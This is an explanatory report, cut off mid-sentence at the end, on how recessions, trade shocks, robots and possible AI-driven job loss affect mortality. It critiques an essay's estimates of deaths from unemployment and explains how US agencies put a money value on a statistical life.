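The design compares harder-hit areas with less-hit ones, so any estimate of national deaths based on it misses what the recession did to the entire country, such as harm from the stock market crash. Economists call this problem the "missing intercept". American mortality improved more slowly after the recession than before it. That may have had nothing to do with the economy, but the comparison between areas cannot rule out a harmful nationwide effect. The severity of a recession may also matter, since a study of almost three dozen countries over 200 years, which Finkelstein and colleagues cite, associated small recessions with lower mortality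 and large ones with higher mortality.

### What longer lives do to the cost of a recession

Economists usually measure the cost of recessions by the share of their spending people would give up to avoid the risk of losing income in future ones. Finkelstein and colleagues added recessions' effect on life expectancy to a standard model. With that effect included, a 45-year-old who values a year of life at five times annual spending and is moderately averse to risk would pay less than half as much. Some older people are better off overall, because they live longer and lose little income. The gains in survival also go to less-educated people, who bear more of the economic losses.

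This does not make recessions desirable. The model omits lost job satisfaction and damage to young people's careers, among other things. If cleaner air saved lives, governments can reduce pollution without putting anyone out of work.

### How both findings can be true

A population's death rate can fall even if losing a job raises a person's risk of dying, because the people who lose their jobs are few and have a low risk of death to begin with. Imagine a region of a million people in which a recession puts 20,000 out of work. As in the earlier example, 3 in every 1,000 of these workers would die in a normal year, and losing their jobs raises that risk by 50%. Suppose that cleaner air and lighter traffic meanwhile reduce deaths among everyone else by 2%.

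| Group | People | Deaths in a normal year | Deaths in the recession | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losers | 20,000 | 60 | 90 | +30 |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 8,000 | 7,840 | −160 |
| Whole region | 1,000,000 | 8,060 | 7,930 | −130 |

Mortality would rise by 50% among the workers who lost their jobs but fall by 1.6% across the region. The extra deaths among those workers equal less than 0.4% of the region's usual total, so even a small fall in everyone else's mortality would hide them.

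The comparison also depends on whether we count people or years of life. If each of the 30 workers lost 30 years of life and each of the 160 other people gained ten, the region would lose 900 life-years and gain 1,600. That is still a net gain, but the benefits are less than twice the losses, compared with more than five times when counting people.

### Trade and lasting job losses

Mortality has risen in places that permanently lost factory jobs. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) began removing trade barriers between the United States and Mexico in 1994. *Trading Goods for Lives* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi, 2026) measured how exposed each commuting zone was to Mexican competition. The most exposed zones had many workers in industries where American tariffs had been high and Mexico was a strong exporter. The paper compared zones with similar shares of manufacturing but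 different manufacturing industries.

Over the next 15 years, mortality was 0.68% higher in a zone with average exposure than it would have been with no exposure. The effect grew gradually as tariffs fell and jobs disappeared. Among men aged 25 to 44 in 1994, mortality rose 8.9% in the most exposed quarter of zones relative to the least exposed quarter. *The Silk Road of Ashes*, an independent study by Noghanibehambari and Fletcher, compared areas of high and low exposure and found a 2.1% rise in mortality among people aged 25 to 55.

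About half of NAFTA's extra deaths were among people over 65, many of them widows. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that some older people may have lost financial help from children or grandchildren who were out of work. They also calculate that their results imply a 15% rise in mortality for each displaced worker, which is close to what Sullivan and von Wachter found in Pennsylvania. But deaths among the workers' relatives and neighbours complicate this comparison, because the calculation counts them as if they were deaths among the workers.

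Counting these deaths can turn a policy's estimated net benefit into a net loss. An earlier estimate put NAFTA's benefit to Americans at 0.11% of real wages. After subtracting the value of the years of life lost, Finkelstein and colleagues found a net loss of 0.17–0.45% of annual spending for a 45-year-old man. They describe the calculation as highly stylised, and it again leaves out nationwide effects, such as any health benefit from cheaper goods.

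Trade with China had similar effects. *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (Pierce and Schott, 2016) found more suicides and related deaths in counties more exposed to liberalised trade, especially among white men. Finkelstein and colleagues then compared how much mortality changes when trade or a recession lowers the share of people with jobs by one percentage point.

| Cause of the fall in employment | Share of the fall that was in manufacturing | Change in mortality per point |
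|---|---|---|
| Great Recession | 15% | −0.75% |
| Ordinary yearly changes | 33% | −0.35% |
| NAFTA | Over 80% | +1.44% |
| Trade with China | Over 90% | +1.54% |

To check whether manufacturing explained the difference, Finkelstein and colleagues split the Great Recession's job losses by sector. A one-point fall in manufacturing employment raised mortality by 1.4%, while the same fall in other employment lowered it by 1.1%. On those figures, a downturn would raise mortality if more than about 44% of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. Their revised paper kept the main conclusion that which sector loses the jobs is critical.

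Nobody yet knows why the sector matters so much. One possible explanation is that manufacturing employs many men of prime working age, who may suffer most from losing work, but the contrast between sectors also appeared when the researchers looked at job losses among other groups. Another possibility is that factory jobs were unusually good, with higher wages and stronger unions, so the workers who were laid off lost more.

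### Robots and plant closures

Industrial robots are a closer precedent for AI than trade is. In *Death by Robots?*, O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) studied their spread across the United States between 1993 and 2007. They estimated that among people aged 45 to 54, each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 men and almost 4 more per 100,000 women. The additional deaths included drug overdoses and suicides.

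Robots can also protect workers. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022), Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues found fewer workplace injuries in parts of the United States that adopted more robots, but more deaths from drugs and alcohol. In Germany, workers more exposed to robots did less physically demanding work and had less disability, with no clear change in mental health. One possible reason for the difference is that German manufacturers were more likely to keep their staff and give them other tasks. If so, the harm depends partly on what employers do with the workers whose tasks they automate.

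Venkataramani and colleagues reported in 2020 that, five years after a car assembly plant closed, deaths from opioid overdoses in the surrounding area were about 85% higher than they would otherwise have been. These overdoses are central to a long dispute about what was killing Americans in declining industrial areas.

### The dispute over "deaths of despair"

In 2015, the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton drew attention to rising deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol among middle-aged white Americans, which they later called "deaths of despair". They attributed these deaths to decades of worsening prospects for people without a college degree. *Deaths of Despair* (Beseran, Pericàs and colleagues, 2022) quotes Case and Deaton as writing that opioid prescriptions "added fuel to the flames" but were not the fundamental cause.

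Other economists think the drugs themselves mattered more than economic decline. In a 2018 paper, Ruhm estimated that economic decline explained less than a tenth of the rise in American drug deaths. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2022) compared states by how strictly they regulated prescriptions when the painkiller OxyContin arrived in 1996. Five states required doctors to use special triplicate forms, and the manufacturer marketed the drug less there. Overdose deaths then grew much more slowly in those states for many years. Differences in economic decline would not easily explain that pattern.

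Evidence from the Great Recession also counts against a simple link between unemployment and despair. Finkelstein and colleagues found that each percentage point of unemployment reduced deaths of despair by 1.4% in 2010–2016. This is compatible with Case and Deaton's view that these deaths result from a slow accumulation of disadvantage, not a temporary loss of income. Data on individuals suggest a similar distinction. One study reviewed by Beseran and colleagues found that suicide was strongly associated with recent job loss, but drug poisoning was associated with having left the labour force. However, illness or addiction could have caused some people to stop working.

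England had a much less severe opioid epidemic than the United States. Even so, Wyatt, Spencer and colleagues (2026), in *Deaths of despair in England, 2014–2022*, found that the rate of such deaths rose by a third, from 22.6 to 30.1 per 100,000 people. In 2022 the rate was about three times as high in the most deprived fifth of areas as in the least deprived. American opioid marketing cannot easily explain the increase, and neither can rising unemployment, because British unemployment fell for most of the period. The study describes trends and does not test their causes.

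The two explanations can both be partly right. A plant closure may make people more likely to misuse drugs, while the drug supply determines how many of them die. But even if supply explained most overdoses, it would not account for the NAFTA results, because mortality there rose for most major causes and the estimate held up when the researchers controlled for exposure to the opioid epidemic.

### Which pattern would AI follow?

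In a recession, jobs and output fall together. AI could eliminate jobs while output grows. Factories and lorries would then keep running and data centres would use more electricity, so the fall in pollution that saved lives in the Great Recession might not occur. In the region of a million people, without the 2% fall in everyone else's mortality, there would be 30 more deaths rather than 130 fewer. If extra pollution instead raised everyone else's mortality by 0.5%, there would be 70 more deaths.

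How much protection would disappear depends on how much pollution contributed, which is unresolved. If cleaner air explained the entire effect of the Great Recession, an AI boom would bring none of that benefit. If it explained only a fifth, mortality could still fall by up to 0.4% for each point rise in unemployment, instead of 0.5%, provided that the other causes depend on employment and not on output. Fewer commuters on the roads might be one such cause. AI could also cause an ordinary recession if people who lost their jobs cut their spending enough to reduce output, and pollution would probably fall then.

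AI may displace mostly office workers, and this could still raise mortality. A one-point fall in employment outside manufacturing went with a 1.1% *fall* in mortality, but that estimate comes from a recession, when people lost their jobs as economic activity shrank around them. It does not show what would happen if an insurer permanently replaced its claims staff while business was growing. If losing manufacturing jobs was deadly because they were well paid and hard to replace, losing a good office job to AI could have similar effects.

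The Great Recession did not measurably lower mortality among Americans with more than a high school diploma, a group that includes many of the office workers whom AI could displace. These workers might therefore face the individual risks of job loss without an offsetting drop in mortality.

The recession results are probably a poor guide to AI-driven unemployment, because the best-supported explanation for them depends on falling output. The studies of trade and robots are a closer match because the lost jobs did not come back. But they mostly concern factory towns, where one industry's decline can damage a whole community. AI might spread its job losses across large cities with many other employers, or affect so many occupations that moving to another city would not help.

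The closure studies could not cover graduates who never get a first job, but population studies offer some evidence about them. Finkelstein and colleagues cite research by Schwandt and von Wachter, which found that Americans who entered the labour market when unemployment was high earned less over the long term and had higher mortality several decades later. If AI mainly reduces hiring, much of its effect on deaths could come too late for even a ten-year study to detect.

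## Estimating deaths from AI-driven job loss

Estimating how many people AI could kill through job loss requires a forecast of how many people will be out of work and a death rate to apply to them. *Labor participation is a high priority AI alignment risk*, an informal essay posted by alx on the EA Forum and LessWrong, where people discuss AI risk, uses both. It concludes that mass unemployment deserves as much attention as AI catastrophes, but that conclusion depends heavily on the death rate. For the same rise in American unemployment, Brenner's coefficient implies about a million more deaths a year, while the coefficient from the Great Recession implies a quarter of a million fewer.

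### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises:

1. *AI will probably cause mass unemployment.* alx put the chance of sustained "real" unemployment above about 20% within 20 years at 30–50%. That is roughly ten times the chance alx gave to an AI catastrophe with hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths, and a hundred times the chance of extinction.
2. *Unemployment kills.* Following Brenner, alx assumed that each one-point rise in unemployment raises mortality by about 2%, or 37,000–48,000 American deaths.
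3. *The toll could therefore be enormous.* It could exceed a million American deaths a year if unemployment stayed above 20%, and 100 million deaths worldwide if global unemployment stayed above 30% for more than a few years.
4. *Expected deaths are a fair way to compare risks.* A 50% chance of 50 million deaths then deserves at least as much attention as a 0.5% chance of 5 billion, because the two products are equal:

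0.5 × 50,000,000 = 25,000,000

0.005 × 5,000,000,000 = 25,000,000.

These numbers do not affect the essay's separate argument that mass unemployment would weaken the institutions needed to deal with other AI risks.

For the first premise, alx relied mainly on estimates of how many jobs AI could affect, such as the International Monetary Fund's figure of 60% in advanced economies, but AI can affect a job without eliminating it. According to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast in October that AI would displace up to 9% of workers over the whole transition and that slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3%. Even if all of those people were out of work at once, unemployment would rise from 4% to about 16%. However, Goldman assumed that AI would raise productivity by only 15%, so its forecast would be too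 low if AI learned to do most jobs.

The estimate also depends on what "real" means in the first premise. alx was wrong to write that official unemployment includes only people who receive benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) counts anyone who has no job, is available for work and has looked for it in the past four weeks. The essay is right that this leaves people out. In October 2026, 7.1 million Americans were unemployed, but another 6.0 million wanted a job without meeting the definition, and 4.8 million worked part-time because they could not get full-time hours. Including both groups would raise the rate from 4.1% to about 10%. A rise to 20% would then be 10 points instead of 16, and the death toll would be correspondingly smaller.

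The second premise's range of 37,000–48,000 deaths doesn't match its figure of 2%. The range fits the 1970s, when 2% of American deaths was about 38,000. The country now has about 3.1 million deaths a year, and 2% of that is 62,000. The claim of a million deaths a year works only with the percentage. Sixteen points at 62,000 deaths each gives about a million, while the essay's range gives 590,000–770,000.

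The fourth premise combines a probability and a death toll that belong to different scenarios. The 50% is the top of the range for unemployment above 20%, but the essay never derives 50 million deaths from unemployment at that level. To see how much job loss 50 million deaths would require, suppose that losing work adds 1.5 deaths per 1,000 people each year, as in the earlier example. Over 20 years, the number of people out of work would have to be:

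50,000,000 ÷ (20 × 0.0015) ≈ 1.7 billion.

That is nearly half of the world's workforce, out of work for two decades.

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questions whether the two risks should compete for attention. She argues that both follow from building AI that can do everything better than people can, and that in likely scenarios they happen together. If so, slowing or controlling the development of such AI would reduce both risks. Ranking them would still matter for measures that address only one, such as unemployment benefits.

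### Three estimates for one shock

Suppose American unemployment rose by 16 points, from 4% to 20%. The first two estimates multiply that rise by a coefficient for the whole population. The third counts only deaths among the people who lose work. The labour force was 170.7 million in October 2026, so a 16-point rise would put another 27.3 million people out of work. If 3 in every 1,000 of them would normally die each year and losing work raises that risk by 50%, about 41,000 more people would die a year.

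| Method | Calculation | Change in US deaths a year | Change in mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brenner's coefficient | 16 × 2% × 3.1 million | about 1 million more | +32% |
| Great Recession coefficient | 16 × −0.5% × 3.1 million | about 250,000 fewer | −8% |
| Individual workers | 27.3 million × 3/1,000 × 50% | about 41,000 more | +1.3% |

The second and third rows can both be true, because the third leaves out everyone who keeps a job. The first is much harder to reconcile with the third. A million extra deaths among 27.3 million people would be about 36 per 1,000 a year, on top of the usual 3, so losing work would have to multiply a person's risk of death by 13. No study of displaced workers has found a lasting effect close to that size. Brenner's figure could be right only if most of the deaths were among people who had not lost their jobs.

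The individual estimate depends greatly on the age of the workers who lose their jobs. At the rates in the Danish closures, 27.3 million displaced workers would have about 5,500 extra deaths a year if all were under 40, and 70,000 if all were in their fifties.

A fourth estimate comes from trade. Another 27.3 million people out of work would lower the share of American adults with jobs by about 10 percentage points. If mortality rose by 1.44% for each point, as it did after NAFTA, the country would have roughly 440,000 more deaths a year. But NAFTA's effects took 15 years to build up.

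These figures make it possible to test the essay's comparison using American deaths on both sides. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion people, about 60% of the world's population, would kill some 200 million Americans if it struck all countries equally. A 0.5% chance of that is about 1 million expected deaths. On the other side, take a 50% chance that unemployment rises by 16 points and stays there for ten years:

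- Brenner's coefficient gives about 5 million expected deaths.
- The NAFTA coefficient gives about 2.2 million.
- The individual estimate gives about 200,000.
- The Great Recession coefficient gives 1.2 million *fewer* deaths.

The two risks would be equal if unemployment caused 200,000 extra deaths a year, or 0.4% more deaths for each percentage point increase in unemployment. The essay's conclusion could therefore hold with a coefficient only a fifth as large as Brenner's. But if the only extra deaths were among people who lost their jobs, the catastrophe would be about five times as important as mass unemployment, even if mass unemployment had a 50% chance of happening.

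### Why a shock this large is hard to extrapolate

All of these estimates take a rate derived from small rises in unemployment and apply it to a much larger one. Even in the worst-hit quarter of areas, the Great Recession raised unemployment by an average of only 6.7 points. Nobody has observed what a 16-point rise does to a modern American city. The estimates also depend on whether the effects of each point add or compound. If they compound, Brenner's coefficient of 2% per point gives a 37% increase in the death rate instead of 32%, or about 160,000 more deaths a year than if they simply add.

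The causes might not scale up either. For cleaner air to save lives in proportion, fine-particle pollution would have to fall by about 28%, which would be unlikely if output kept growing.

The risk to each displaced worker could be higher or lower than in the closure studies. Those studies cover people who lost jobs while most of their neighbours still had them, and job loss was deadlier in Danish areas with high unemployment. With 27 million more people unemployed, a state's benefit fund might also run out. But governments might respond to such a visible crisis with emergency payments and free health care, which they rarely offer after a single plant closes.

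The speed of job loss also matters, but none of the formulas includes it. A 16-point rise in one year would leave millions of people looking for work at the same time, whereas over 20 years many of the same jobs could disappear as people retired.

### The Swedish calculation

Researchers used the individual method early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they feared that lockdowns would cause lasting unemployment. In *Interventions to suppress the coronavirus pandemic will increase unemployment*, Rosén and Stenbeck (2020) estimated the effect on deaths if another 100,000 Swedes lost work. They started with the normal risk of death for each age and sex, which ranged from 0.02% a year for 20-year-old women to 0.82% for 64-year-old men. They multiplied these risks by the relative risks in the review by Roelfs and colleagues, which were 1.73 for people under 40, 1.77 for people in their forties and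 1.25 for people aged 50 to 64.

The result was 200 extra deaths a year, 126 of them among men. That would be 800 deaths over four years and 1,800 over nine. Selection probably inflates this estimate. Rosén and Stenbeck did not correct for it, although they noted that a study of Sweden's recession in the 1990s had found somewhat smaller effects.

They also applied the Swedish result to other countries, in figures they called "somewhat speculative and very tentative". For the United States, they estimated 206,058 deaths over four years if unemployment rose by 300%. But they adjusted only for the size of each country's labour force, not for its unemployment rate. A 300% rise from the American rate of 3.6% would add 10.8 percentage points, but their estimate corresponds to a rise of about 16 points. With the smaller rise, the same method gives about 139,000 deaths.

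The table above also happens to use a 16-point rise. For that rise, the Swedish method gives about 52,000 American deaths a year, compared with 41,000 here, so two versions of the individual method roughly agree. But they could share the same errors, since both assume that the relative risk stays constant as unemployment rises.

The pandemic also showed how much a forecast of deaths from job loss depends on how long unemployment stays high. American unemployment reached 14.7% in April 2020 but was below 4% again by the end of 2021. A forecast that assumed four years of high unemployment would have greatly overstated the deaths.

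### What has happened so far

Mass unemployment has not arrived. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month (CBS News, *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). The low rate is partly misleading. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that it fell from 4.1% because people left the workforce, which shrank by 178,000 in a month and by 1 million in a year. People who retire, return to education or give up looking for work all leave the workforce, so its decline does not show how many had lost a job, to AI or anything else.

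Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, explains that the count includes only announced cuts and omits vacancies that employers leave unfilled. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 4,247 announced AI-related job cuts in 2023 and 54,836 in 2025 (Kandasamy 2026, *GAGI*). The monthly figure peaked at 38,579 in May 2026, about 40% of all announced cuts, then fell to 1,265 by October. Goldman expects more AI-related cuts in the next recession, because companies have historically automated routine jobs mainly when the economy was weak.

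AI has also created jobs. Goldman estimated that employment in construction linked to data centres was 319,000 above its normal trend. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* put the total at around 1 million new American jobs, including technical work and jobs at AI companies. Both estimates compare employment with what it would otherwise have been, so they are less direct than a count of layoffs. According to SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026), The Economist cautioned that not all of the jobs could be attributed to AI.

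The clearest sign of harm is among young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations, mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because of layoffs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

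Whether AI is responsible for rising unemployment in the occupations exposed to it is still disputed. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used unemployment insurance records to show that the risk of unemployment in these occupations began rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. The rise closely followed interest rates, and after accounting for them, the paper found no significant additional effect following the release.

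Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap among young workers kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. Insurance records miss graduates who have never had a job, which makes the two results easier to reconcile. But Frank and colleagues also studied LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates were already entering exposed occupations at lower rates before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

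*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports no clear difference in payroll changes between industries more and less exposed to AI up to early 2026. But a slowly spreading effect would look the same at this stage as no effect.

### How many deaths would these layoffs imply?

Taking Goldman's count at face value, and using the same risks as before, the calculation is:

208,000 × 3/1,000 × 50% = 312 extra deaths a year.

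That is fewer deaths than the United States has from all causes in an average hour. The toll so far is probably in the low hundreds, because companies announced about half of these layoffs after March 2026. It could grow for years even if the layoffs stopped. At the rates found after the Danish closures, in data that covered only men, 208,000 displaced workers would have about 750 extra deaths within four years and 2,300 within twenty.

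Age could move these figures up or down. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are affected most when they lose jobs exposed to AI. Their higher baseline risk of death would raise the estimated toll. The calculation mostly omits recent graduates because they were not laid off.

If Goldman's forecast of about 15 million displaced workers over a decade came true, the Danish rates would imply about 54,000 extra deaths among those workers within four years of losing their jobs, and 167,000 within twenty. These totals are far below the essay's, but they are still a large loss of life, and they do not require unemployment to reach 20% at any point.

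### Attributing deaths to AI

Attributing these deaths to AI assumes that AI caused the layoff and that the layoff caused the death. The first assumption is doubtful in many cases. Frank and colleagues discuss "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for cuts they are making for financial reasons, such as overhiring during the pandemic. A company might also lay people off to pay for data centres, without any AI system taking over their work. AI would then be a cause of the job loss, but not in the way most people mean when they say AI took someone's job.

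The 208,000 figure could just as easily be too low, since an employer may avoid mentioning AI to protect its reputation, or may cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. The figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit.

The second claim is true of some workers and not others, and nobody can tell which. Suppose AI really caused half of the layoffs for which companies blamed it. If losing a job raises the risk of death by 50%, then 1.5 of every 4.5 deaths among displaced workers are due to the job loss. The chance that AI caused a given worker's death is:

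1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

A family suing the employer or the AI developer would normally have to show that AI-driven job loss more likely than not caused the death, and a one-in-six probability would fall well short. Yet across 10,000 deaths with that probability, AI-driven job loss would have caused about 1,700. As with asbestos and lung cancer, the evidence can support an estimate of the total without showing which deaths are included in it.

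The total also depends on what would have happened without AI. Some of the workers would have lost their jobs in the next recession anyway. For them, AI brought the job loss forward, and a careful estimate would count only the extra years of risk.

### Should lives saved by AI be subtracted?

AI may also save lives, for example by helping doctors diagnose cancer earlier. A *gross* count includes only the deaths AI causes, while a *net* count subtracts the deaths it prevents. Suppose that in one year layoffs due to AI caused 2,000 deaths and medical AI prevented 10,000. The gross count would be 2,000 deaths, and the net count would be −8,000, meaning 8,000 lives saved.

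The net figure is the right one for deciding whether a country is better off with AI than without it, but it would be misleading for deciding what to do about layoffs. A hospital can use AI to read scans whether or not an insurer replaces its claims staff, so the 10,000 lives saved do not depend on the 2,000 deaths. If extending laid-off workers' health insurance could prevent most of those deaths, the success of medical AI would be no reason to withhold that coverage. This would change if the two effects were inseparable, for example if a rule that prevented the layoffs also kept the diagnostic software off the market.

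The Economist's million new jobs outnumber the layoffs by about five to one, but the people who gain jobs may have little in common with those who lose them. A 55-year-old copywriter in Ohio is unlikely to become an electrician at a data centre in Louisiana. New jobs would reduce the death toll directly if laid-off workers took them. Otherwise, the benefit would depend on how much getting a job lengthens an unemployed person's life, and researchers know less about that than about the harm of losing a job.

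A net count also has to include other harms, such as the pollution from generating power for data centres. Rosén and Stenbeck left such side effects out of their total, though they acknowledged that lockdowns might reduce air pollution and accidents at work. AI has more possible side effects, and most have no reliable estimate. Publishing the gains and losses separately before adding them up would at least show which numbers were missing.

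The choice between gross and net counts matters most when someone compares job loss with a catastrophe. People usually count a catastrophe gross, so they don't subtract the patients AI has cured from the expected deaths in an AI-assisted pandemic. Subtracting those patients only from the deaths after layoffs would make job loss look less important only because of the counting method.

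## Putting a money value on small risks of death

A government that has estimated the deaths from AI-driven job loss still has to decide how much to spend to prevent them. For risks such as unsafe cars or contaminated food, US agencies usually make this decision using the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. At the current American value of about $14 million, a diffuse harm that killed 1,000 people a year would cost about $14 billion a year. The method is less reliable for catastrophes, and it fails when most of a population would die.

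### How the calculation works

The formula is a simple division:

VSL = willingness to pay ÷ change in risk

Suppose people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death:

$1,000 ÷ 1/10,000 = $10,000,000.

If 10,000 people each paid $1,000 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, they would pay $10 million in total and could expect one fewer death among them, but none of them has agreed to die for $10 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a similar example, in which 100,000 people each pay $100, and stresses that the result is not a price for any particular person's certain death.

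The approach goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. Economists had often valued a death by the earnings lost, which made a retired person's life worth almost nothing. Schelling argued that they should ask what a lower risk was worth to the people who faced it. He also gave an early example of the preference for identified victims, observing that people will send money for a little girl's operation but hardly react to news that a few more patients will die because hospitals are underfunded.

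### Evidence from wages and surveys

*Wage studies* compare pay in jobs that differ in danger. If roofers face an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and earn $1,000 more than similar workers in safer jobs, their VSL is $10 million. This assumes that the roofers know the risk and could have taken the safer job. Dangerous work is often unpleasant in other ways, and if part of the extra pay compensates for noise or night shifts, the estimate will be too high. It will be too low if the people who take such jobs mind danger less than most, or have too few alternatives to insist on higher pay. Wage studies also leave out children, pensioners and everyone else without a job.

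*Surveys* can include those groups, because researchers ask people what they would pay for a given reduction in risk. But the payments are hypothetical, and tiny probabilities are hard to picture. Someone might offer $500 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the same $500 to remove a risk five times as large. The first answer implies a VSL of $5 million, and the second implies $1 million.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, cite a review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that covered 277 studies from 49 countries. The estimates vary widely, however, and even a large number of studies can still share the same biases.

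### The values US agencies use

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) values a death in 2026 at $14.1 million as a central estimate, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The current version of the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a very similar figure of $14.2 million for 2025. Its figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the increase reflects inflation and higher real incomes. EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts then update. Fortune (2026) put the updated figure at about $11.7 million.

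EPA still used the VSL early in President Trump's second term, which began in January 2025. On January 12, 2026, it stopped assigning any money value to the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It announced the change in an analysis of new pollution limits for gas turbines. Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) quotes EPA's explanation that earlier analyses "often provided the public with false precision and confidence".

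The Fortune opinion piece described the new value of a life as zero. That is a fair description of the current dollar totals for these two pollutants, but EPA has not set the VSL itself to zero. An agency spokesperson told Axios that not putting a dollar value on health effects was not the same as ignoring them (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). EPA also promised to resume assigning dollar values once its models met "rigorous" standards.

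The omission may have made little difference to the turbine analysis. EPA (2026) estimated that the rule would save industry a net $33.8–87.0 million over eight years and change emissions of nitrogen oxides by fewer than 300 tons in any year. The precedent matters more, because cleaner air has accounted for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades. When EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it expected to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and valued the net health benefits at up to $46 billion. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that EPA's recent and proposed rollbacks would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050, the kind of deaths that would no longer have a dollar value in EPA's own calculations.

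Hubbell and Krupnick reply that EPA had published ranges alongside its central estimates for decades. (Hubbell used to lead the agency's work on measuring the benefits of clean air.) They add that the costs of regulation are uncertain too, yet EPA still reports them in dollars. Their reply is strong, because the remedy for an estimate that is too precise is a wider range, and very few experts would put the bottom of that range at zero.

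The change also broke with a long-standing bipartisan practice. According to The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026), agencies under successive administrations had relied on the VSL to value reductions in the risk of death.

### Counting years instead of deaths

The VSL gives every death the same value, whatever the victim's age. The main alternative is to put a value on each life-year lost. HHS starts with an average 40-year-old, who can expect to live another 40.7 years. It then discounts future years by 3% a year, on the principle that a benefit in the distant future is worth less than the same benefit now, which reduces the 40.7 years to 23.1:

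$14.1 million ÷ 23.1 ≈ $611,000 per life-year.

The discount rate has a large effect. At 7%, a life-year is worth $1.03 million.

A *quality-adjusted life-year* (QALY) also takes health into account. Analysts multiply each year by a health score, where 1 means full health and 0 means death, so two years at a score of 0.5 make one QALY. Most people spend some of their remaining years in poor health, so a 40-year-old has fewer QALYs left than years. Each QALY is therefore worth more than a year of life, at $726,000 using the 3% rate.

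Counting years of life saved instead of deaths prevented can reverse a decision. Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety programmes. One would save 1,000 people aged 80, who would each live nine more years, and the other would save 400 people aged 20, who would each live 60 more. The first programme prevents more deaths, but the second saves 24,000 years of life compared with the first's 9,000.

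| Measure | 1,000 people aged 80 | 400 people aged 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Value using the VSL | $14.1 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Life-years saved | 9,000 | 24,000 |
| Value of those life-years, discounted at 3% | $4.8 billion | $6.8 billion |

The VSL favours the older group, while life-years favour the younger one. QALYs would favour the younger group even more if the 80-year-olds were in worse health. QALYs would also place less value on saving a disabled person than a healthy person of the same age, which many people consider discriminatory.

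US agencies have had little success varying the VSL by age. In 2003, EPA provoked an outcry when it gave a lower value to people over 65, and agencies have avoided a "senior discount" ever since. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the value for children to about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, objecting in its Federal Register notice (2026) that the evidence came from only four studies and that the value of protecting someone would halve when they turned 18. A more modest option is to report QALYs alongside the VSL, which HHS's *Updating Value per Statistical Life Estimates* (2021) recommends as an additional check when a rule mainly affects the very young or the very old.

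### The cost of 1,000 excess deaths a year

Suppose that AI-driven job loss causes 1,000 excess deaths a year in the United States. Using the HHS value, the annual cost is:

1,000 × $14.1 million = $14.1 billion.

The low and high estimates give $6.6 billion and $21.5 billion. These figures cover only the deaths, so lost wages, illness and distress would be additional. Age matters because older workers had by far the highest rate of extra deaths after the Danish plant closures. If all 1,000 victims were 55 and would otherwise have lived another 25 years, valuing the life-years lost would give about $10.6 billion.

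A government could use such a figure to judge a policy. If extending health insurance for laid-off workers cost $3 billion a year and prevented 300 of the deaths, it would cost $10 million for each death prevented. The policy would be worth its cost at the central value of $14.1 million. At the low value of $6.6 million, it would be worth its cost only if it had other benefits, as paying workers' medical bills surely would.

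Shared among 340 million Americans, $14.1 billion comes to about $41 each, which is roughly what the average person would pay to avoid a 1 in 340,000 risk. But the risk would fall mostly on people who had lost their jobs. With 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000 displaced workers, as in the earlier examples, 1,000 deaths would mean about 667,000 displaced workers. For each of them, avoiding the added risk would be worth:

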